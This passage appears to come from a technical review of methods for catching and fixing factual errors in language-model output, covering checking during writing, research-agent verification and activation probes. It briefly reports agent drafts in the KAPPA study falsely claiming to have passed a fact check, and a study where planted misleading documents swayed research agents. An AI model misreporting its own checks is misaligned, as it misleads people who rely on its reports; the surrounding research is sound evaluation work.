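For biographies, EVER took 195.7 seconds when checking from memory, 141.8 when it searched after each sentence and 115.4 when it also searched before writing. RARR, which corrects the text after it is written, took 210.5. The version of EVER with the most searches was the fastest, probably because fewer of its sentences needed repair. EVER also checks the concepts in a sentence in parallel. Checking during writing therefore needn't be slower than correcting the text afterwards, but a shorter biography would also take less time. Kang and colleagues give no times for writing without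 checks or with only a single search beforehand, so the delay added by EVER's checks is unknown.

### Streaming-VR and the cost of repair

The comparison by Ko and colleagues is better controlled, though it measures something different. Their system, Streaming-VR, rewrites only the sentences that its checking model labels false, while the alternative, Full-VR, rewrites the whole answer if any sentence is labeled false. Both methods use the same labels, so they repair the same answers.

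Streaming-VR and Full-VR produced answers of nearly equal quality. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the ASQA questions, both methods scored 29.4 without passages. With five passages, Streaming-VR scored 34.0 and Full-VR scored 34.2. GPT-4o did the rewriting in each case, and Ko and colleagues conclude that the rewriting model largely determines the final quality.

Streaming-VR needed fewer tokens for the repairs. Ko and colleagues define its efficiency as

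efficiency = 1 − T_S / T_F

where T_S and T_F are the average numbers of tokens that the repairing model writes per answer under Streaming-VR and Full-VR. For Mistral 7B's answers without passages, these were 68.6 and 113.6, so the saving was 1 − 68.6/113.6 = 39.6%. Ko and colleagues report average savings of 39.8% on ASQA and 31.5% on QuoteSum, although the six QuoteSum settings in their main table average 30.0%.

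The Streaming-VR paper attributes the savings to stopping errors before they spread, but its experiment could not have shown this effect because the model had already written each answer in full. Neither the method section nor the appendix describes the model rewriting later sentences after a repair. The number of tokens checked under Streaming-VR also equals the number in the original answer, which is consistent with no such rewriting. The savings come from leaving true sentences unchanged, which a program can also do after the text is complete.

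In a separate timing test, Streaming-VR took 3.07 seconds to refine an incorrect answer and Full-VR took 5.98 seconds. Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting in this test instead of GPT-4o. Llama's own answers on ASQA hardly improved when it repaired them, so the speed gain was measured with a different repairing model from the quality gains.

### The cost of reading the text again

Ko and colleagues' formula ignores the cost of checking. They state that both methods check the same number of tokens, since each sentence needs one verdict. But Streaming-VR's checking model receives all the earlier sentences again with each new one. For n sentences of L tokens each, it reads

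L + 2L + … + nL = n(n + 1)L / 2

tokens in total, while a single check of the whole answer reads nL. The ratio is (n + 1)/2. An answer of 143.8 tokens in four sentences would require reading about 360 tokens, or about 575 if it had seven sentences. (The appendix gives the average as seven sentences but then sets n to 4.) The repairing model also reads the question and any passages again for each repair, and the formula leaves that out too.

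A program can avoid much of this work by reusing stored computation for text that hasn't changed. The checking model still has to process the previous sentence again, because its input contains a separator before the newest sentence, and the separator moves when a sentence is added. A repair also invalidates the stored computation from that point onward.

The appendix compares total times under the assumption that a check takes the same time whatever the length of the text. If t_V is the time for one check and t_R the time to write one repair token, the totals are

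Full-VR: t_V + T_F × t_R

Streaming-VR: n × t_V + T_S × t_R

With Mistral's figures, Streaming-VR is faster if (n − 1) × t_V is less than 45 × t_R. For seven sentences, a check must therefore take less than 7.5 times as long as writing one token. That is plausible for a small model reading a paragraph, so the conclusion may well hold for short answers. A long report would need more checks, with more text in each.

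Newer systems also need less computation to correct a finished answer. *FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the old text as a guess at the new text. Suppose the repair changes a museum's opening year from 1997 to 1998. The model tests several words of the old answer in one step, accepts those it would have written anyway, and generates "1998" where they differ. An unchanged token then takes much less computation than a new one, so counting repair tokens overstates the advantage of rewriting single sentences. The benefit would be smaller for Full-VR, which often restructures the whole answer.

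FastDC also starts each check before the previous one has finished, and repeats it if a correction changes the answer. With these and other changes, Qwen2.5-14B's average time to a final answer fell by 34.4% for short answers and 18.4% for long ones. Reusing text without the other changes reduced the number of long answers completed per second by 16%, because it interfered with other work on the same processor. Li and colleagues had to separate the two kinds of computation before reusing text increased that number.

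Grading has also become faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that its system took an average of 23 seconds to check a response, compared with 104 for VeriScore, which extracts claims sentence by sentence. The advantage was larger for longer responses. The system only grades text, so a program that also corrects errors would take longer.

### How much is left to gain on newer models

All the writing models in these comparisons came out in 2024 or earlier. The best version of EVER left 4.2% of GPT-3.5's claims unsupported. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking on FActScore prompts, given earlier, are 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it. The graders differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a 2025 model with no added checks seems to do about as well on biographies as GPT-3.5 did with EVER's full checking loop.

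The large gains of 2023 therefore can't recur on well-documented subjects. EVER cut the errors that remained after a search by a third to two-fifths, and that gain is the most likely to carry over. The same reduction would lower a 1.0% error rate by about 0.4 percentage points, assuming that the checks don't damage true sentences and that the remaining errors are as easy to find as GPT-3.5's were.

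Difficult questions such as those in HalluHard leave more room for improvement, because leading models still made many errors on them with search. Some of those errors arose because the models couldn't open the papers they cited. A checking loop that reads only search snippets would have the same problem, whether it ran between sentences or at the end of the answer.

Correcting finished text still helps some newer models. *FactCorrector* (2026) reports higher factual precision after correction for four open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but does not compare this with correction during writing.

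Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran an experiment close to the one proposed earlier for isolating the effect of a repair. They took 111 answers with errors from three instruction-tuned models, one of them a reasoning model, replaced the first wrong fact in each, and had the model continue from there. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

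Putting in a different wrong fact produced about as large an apparent benefit as the early repair. Sadi and colleagues also asked for each of the 111 facts separately, and the models answered only 2 correctly. In the 2023 snowballing tests, by contrast, models often rejected their own false claims when asked about them alone.

Selection is one likely reason for the result, because if the researchers choose answers that contain errors and have the model rewrite the rest, some of the new versions will be better by chance. Changing the fact may also remove a false detail that later claims depended on, whether or not the replacement is true. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that the rest improved because the repaired sentence was true. The questions were obscure and the model had no search results, so it may have had no correct facts to continue with.

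### Agents that search while they work

Many current systems search repeatedly before and while writing a report. The natural time to check their findings is between research steps, since a wrong finding can lead to useless searches as well as false sentences. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divided the work of research agents into three equal stages and traced later errors to earlier ones. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first stage. But an early error has more later steps to affect, so some of this imbalance would appear even if agents made mistakes at a constant rate.

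*PANINI-DR* (2026) tests the value of checking each finding before an agent uses it again. The researchers ran the same agent with and without a review by a language model and checks of the sources:

| Question set | Score without checks | Score with checks | Prompt tokens without checks | Prompt tokens with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP, 150 questions | 57.3% | 73.3% | 453,000 | 1,042,000 |
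| FRAMES, 200 questions | 69.5% | 79.5% | 35,000 | 125,000 |
| MoNaCo, 200 questions | 0.517 (F1) | 0.583 (F1) | 47,000 | 288,000 |

These are large gains over a recent system that already searches. The checks also multiplied prompt tokens by two to six, partly because failed checks triggered more research. The test didn't include a version that used the same number of tokens for extra searching, so the gains may not come from verification alone. It also didn't include a check of the finished answer.

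Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, compared checking numbers after each of four agents with checking them only at the end. The agents, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked in sequence on financial questions. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced the report and a reviewer edited it. Each received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar changed 346 numbers in the researcher's output, then used the same number-matching program for both kinds of check.

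| | No check | Check at the end | Check after each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison's design favours early checks, because they passed corrections to the next agent while the check at the end could only detect errors. Singh and Pawar nevertheless describe it as a test of timing alone. In a separate experiment with another model, a similar program found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, compared with 91.9% in the researcher's output. A final check that could correct errors might have removed many of them, though a wrong figure is harder to trace once an analyst has turned it into a percentage.

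The quality scores are also noisy. Reports checked at the end scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the check changed nothing in them. The drop of 0.51 with early checks is larger and has a likely cause. For about a third of the errors caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report.

The first check, run after the researcher, caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar planted every error at that first stage, so the later checks had no new planted errors to find. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a small budget should check the extracted facts before an agent calculates or writes anything with them.

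Checks can also fail because the evidence is bad. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading documents to the sources available to research agents. Adding a single document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%, even though five models with search had all judged every document misleading when asked about it directly.

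Zhu and colleagues tried prompting the agent to verify evidence throughout its research, and using a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim. Each method reduced the number of false conclusions, but some remained even when both were used. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the misleading documents. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence whenever it enters the agent's notes or conclusions, but during the research they tested only an instruction to the agent, not a separate check at each step.

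Checking everything may be impractical in long reports. *DeepFact* (2026) found that one research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a person can take hours to resolve a difficult one. Some errors arise only when an agent writes up its findings, after any check on the research itself. *KAPPA* (2026) describes agents that check proofs in statistics papers and then report on them. A separate fact check of the first drafts of these reports found 9 to 25 problems in each, at most two of them major. Most were small, such as wrong line numbers, but some drafts stated that they had already passed the fact check.

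## Detecting a false entity while it is being written

Most of the methods described so far wait until at least the end of a sentence. A program can react sooner by reading the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. A small classifier called a probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the token belongs to a false entity. If the model has just given 1954 as Rick Mahler's birth year, the program can flag the year before the model writes the next word.

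In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (September 2025) trained such probes on long answers from five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Labelling the training text

A probe learns from examples of true and false entities. To collect them, Obeso and colleagues wrote about ten times as many prompts as LongFact contains, including requests for biographies, research references and accounts of legal cases. After a model had answered the prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet listed the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be correct in its context, so a real university would count as false if the person never studied there. The labels apply to the original words, so the program can assign them to individual tokens.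 It couldn't do this with atomic claims, because they are rewritten.

A human annotator who checked 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (80.6%) but rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly judged every planted error it had extracted, so all 175 misses came from the extraction step.

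The false alarms could be a bigger problem for training. If a fifth of the entities in an answer were false, then for every 100 entities these rates would produce about 16 correct "hallucinated" labels and 13 incorrect ones.

### The probe and its loss

The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i at one layer, about 95% of the way through the model. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Running the probe takes very little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway.

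Training is harder because a label covers a whole entity, while the mistake may lie in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The first sum covers all tokens and the second covers the labelled entities s. The label y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, which are far more numerous.

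Suppose that "born in 2002" is false and the probe gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Before weighting, the first part of the loss adds 3.0 + 3.0 + 2.3 + 0.1 = 8.4, mostly from the three low values, even though the probe has found the mistake. The second part uses only the highest value and adds 0.1. For a true entity, the second part pushes every token's probability down, because a single high value would set the maximum.

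During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe gets feedback on every token, and later it can focus on the token that reveals the error. The program also scores a finished entity by the highest score among its tokens, much as Varshney and colleagues used the lowest token probability.

A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. These improve detection but also change what the model writes. With unrestricted adapters, GPT-4.1 rated the answers of the adapted Llama 3.1 8B above those of the original model in only 35.9% of comparisons. Penalizing changes to the model's token probabilities raised this to 52.8% and lowered the detection AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

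### Results on long answers

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The third column shows the share of false entities that each method caught when it also flagged 10% of the true ones. Training did not include the medical questions.

| Method | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: false entities caught | Medical questions: AUROC | Trivia questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
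| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

To calculate semantic entropy in a long answer, the program goes back to the point just before an entity and has the model continue ten times. It groups the continuations by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This takes far more computation than running a probe. Like token probabilities, semantic entropy probably raises false alarms wherever several continuations would be correct.

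When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models directly whether sentences from their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Training the models for this task improved the result only marginally. The activations evidently contain information about errors, but the models don't use it well in their answers.

All the AUROC values for long answers measure agreement with Claude's labels, which count "Insufficient Information" as a hallucination. A probe that reacted to obscure facts would therefore score well even if many of them were true. Switching to labels from Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01, but that doesn't rule this out, because a different model applying the same rule would also label true facts as hallucinations if it couldn't find them on the web.

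Flags are also less reliable when the model makes few errors. If 2% of the entities were false, only one in eight flags from the probe with adapters would be correct, compared with one in fifteen from Focus, the best of the scores tested in HalluEntity.

### Reading another model's text

A probe on one model can also check text from another. The program runs the first model over the text and reads its activations, which requires an extra pass. In most combinations, the AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the probe's own model. A developer whose writing model is available only through a commercial service could therefore use an open-weight model to check its text.

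This may work less well for the strongest writing models. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that a smaller checker may lack the knowledge to recognize some true statements. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses a separate model's activations to judge whole responses and reports an AUROC of 0.894. But the F1 score was only about 0.40 for two writing models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses.

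### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues tried one way of acting on a probe during writing. If any token scored above 0.5, the program stopped the model and replaced the answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". They tested this on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The accuracy and attempt rates for Llama 3.3 70B imply these results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
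|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| Stopped by the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe prevented most of the wrong answers, but it also prevented more than half of the right ones. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

The same rule would be impractical for a long article. With a false alarm rate of 10%, an article containing 60 true entities would pass without a false alarm only about once in 550 attempts, if the alarms were independent. A program that writes long text has to revise the doubtful words or look them up instead.

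### Later and earlier probes

Three months after that study, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways. On LongFact answers, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but at a false alarm rate of 10% the new probe caught only slightly more errors than the linear one (70% against 69%). On medical questions, the linear probe had a slightly higher AUROC (0.965 against 0.955).

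Liang and Wang scored tokens instead of entities, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In their table, every probe's accuracy also matches its AUROC to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The case for more complicated probes is therefore still weak.

A probe can also predict an error before the model has written anything. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, trained classifiers on the activations for the question alone. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, these classifiers were 70% to 77% accurate at predicting whether the answer would be wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 78% to 82% for classifiers that waited for the answer and used its activations too.

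### Deleting the last few words

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, found a larger difference on a set of science questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.65 before the answer to 0.87 after it. Their probes also tended to react slightly after the mistake. A program can't tell much from "located in New" until the model adds "Zealand". Their method, Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, therefore lets the model write a few more tokens and then goes back:

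1. Probes at every layer estimate the probability that the newest token is a hallucination, and the program averages their outputs.
2. If any of the last ten tokens scores above 0.5, the program deletes all ten.
3. The model writes five alternative continuations of up to 20 tokens.
4. The program keeps the one with the best score and lets the model carry on from there.

The score of a continuation is

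f = Σ [log p(xᵢ) − 0.1 log zᵢ]

where p is the model's probability for a token and zᵢ is the probes' estimate that it is a hallucination. A small zᵢ raises the score, so the program prefers text that is both likely and low in risk.

The training labels need no web search. The model answers questions whose correct answers the researchers already have. For each wrong answer, the program inserts the correct answer g at every position i in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

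Sᵢ = Σⱼ log p(gⱼ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, g₀, …, gⱼ₋₁)

The position with the highest value is labelled as the error. If the model wrongly puts Fullers Bridge in New Zealand, that position is presumably just after "located in", where "Australia" would have fitted best.

The improvement in biographies was small. The table gives the FActScores, including those for a version that used token probabilities instead of the probes. That version went back whenever the second most likely token was at least 70% as probable as the most likely one.

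| Model | Unaided | With probes | With the probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.6 | 33.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.9 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 28.1 | 25.1 |

The probes beat the probability rule on all three models. They added about 5% to the writing time when the program deleted nothing, and about 20% when it went back ten times. Having the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer took more than five times as long as writing without checks.

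Even with the probes, more than 60% of the claims had no support. EVER with web search raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 40 points, while this method raised it by less than one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that a model has trouble correcting a wrong belief when detection and correction both rely on the same internal representations. If the model has never learned where the bridge is, all five continuations may be wrong. Guo and colleagues leave adding an outside knowledge source to future work.

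### Blocking a number before it appears

*Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Beccard, 2026) describes LettucePrevent, a program for answers that should follow supplied documents. It acts one step earlier, before a token enters the text, by comparing the most likely next tokens with the documents and sharply lowering the scores of those without support. It doesn't use the writing model's activations, but it needs control over how that model picks its tokens.

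The simplest version checks only numbers and rejects any that the documents don't contain. *LettucePrevent* (2026), an accompanying article, uses the example of a company with revenue of 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022. The rule would stop a model from writing that revenue reached 3,200 million. It would also block the correct statement that revenue grew by 29%, because that figure isn't in the documents. And it would allow the false claim that revenue was 2,400 million in 2022, since that number appears in them.

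On 942 summaries, the rule reduced unsupported numbers written in digits from 157 to 22 for Mistral 7B, and by about two-thirds for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 2 7B. Some models wrote numbers as words instead, which the rule doesn't cover. With those included, unsupported numbers fell by 52% to 65%. Writing took 5% to 9% longer.

Beccard also trained a small language model to detect other unsupported details in the same way, but its F1 score was only 0.39. When used during writing, it led to a statistically significant improvement for only one of three models, Llama 2 7B. Another automatic detector counted 27% fewer unsupported passages, but the writing took more than eight times as long. The rule for numbers works because a program can look up an exact string of digits, but names and relations can rarely be checked so simply.

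### What a probe cannot supply

A probe's score doesn't provide evidence for a claim or the right fact when the claim is false. In the system that Prasad and colleagues built on Gemma 3 12B, probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct. The model then had to deal with each flagged statement from memory. It corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly, so it supplied the right fact for only about one in eight of all its hallucinations.

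Another possible remedy is to change the activations, but the evidence conflicts. Alnuhait and colleagues adjusted them before the model began to answer, and GPT-4o more often picked the resulting answers as more factual. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering activations did not correct errors in any of the seven models tested.

Probes also need access to the model's internals. The company that runs a commercial model can use probes, but an outside developer has to run a second model over the text. Each probe works only on the model it was trained on, although the training text can come from another model. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether its labelled examples came from that model or from Llama 3.1 8B.

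The hardest errors to detect are false relations between real entities. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are real, but the person may never have been elected. Claude sometimes labelled such a phrase as a whole, so the probes had some examples to learn from. But Obeso and colleagues do not report separately how many of these errors the probes caught.

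Probes that read a model's activations may miss false entities that have a real connection to the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the result is true. False statements based on real associations arose in much the same way as correct ones. If Mahler had lived in Jupiter, Florida, for example, a model might recall the town and wrongly make it his birthplace. A probe could then rate the town as unlikely to be false, while a web search for his birthplace should still expose the mistake.

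### Choosing what to look up

A probe could still save many searches. It would score each concept while the model wrote the sentence, and the program would accept the low-scoring concepts and search only for the rest. One of the probes that Prasad and colleagues trained also marks where each entity begins and ends, so the program might not need a separate call to the model to list the entities.

The rates given so far allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 concepts are false. The probe catches 72% of them and flags 10% of the true ones, and the search check works as well as Varshney and colleagues' did in 2023. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results would be:

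| | Search for every concept | Search only for flagged concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts searched | 1,000 | 131 |
| False concepts caught | 44 | 32 |
| True concepts rejected | 301 | 30 |

The program would miss 12 more errors but need about an eighth of the searches. It would reject only a tenth as many true concepts, because most of them would never reach the unreliable search check. A true sentence of average length would pass 90% of the time instead of 29%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since an obscure but true fact may cause a false alarm at both stages.

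The program would also pause less often. If each check takes four seconds, as assumed earlier, a ten-sentence biography would take about 20 seconds instead of 45. A developer could reduce the risk from false relations by searching for the facts that later sentences depend on, whatever the probe's score.

No published test seems to have used a probe to choose which facts in a long answer get a web search. Prasad and colleagues suggest, as future work, using a more resource-intensive verifier when their probes are unsure. *Detection Without Correction* proposes using a probe to trigger a search before the model starts to answer. The DRAD experiments, described earlier, did test selective searching during writing, but with token probabilities instead of a probe.

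The closest test with a probe is *ReProbe* (2025), which concerns reasoning. A probe scores each step of a solution, and only the uncertain steps go to a much larger model trained to grade reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, this method matched the larger model's performance while skipping about 56% of its checks. However, a wrong step in a calculation is a different kind of error from a wrong birthplace, and the larger model didn't search for evidence.

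Selective checking can let through more unsupported claims even when average accuracy doesn't fall. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a similar arrangement without probes, in which a cheap model judged whether evidence supported each claim and passed only low-confidence cases to a leading language model. Average accuracy was 74.1%, against 73.8% for the leading model alone, and the cost fell from $8.93 to $2.92 per 1,000 claims. But the share of unsupported claims that the system accepted rose from 14% to 19%. The test was also too small to show that using confidence to select which claims to pass on worked better than selecting them at random.

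A probe needs the same comparison, and also one with token probabilities, which take even less compute. In *Detection Without Correction*, a model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as probes did in every model with more than 410 million parameters, but Obeso and colleagues found that probes did clearly better in long answers. To find out which is more useful here, a researcher could allow the same number of searches for concepts chosen by a probe, by token probability and at random, then count the errors left in each text.
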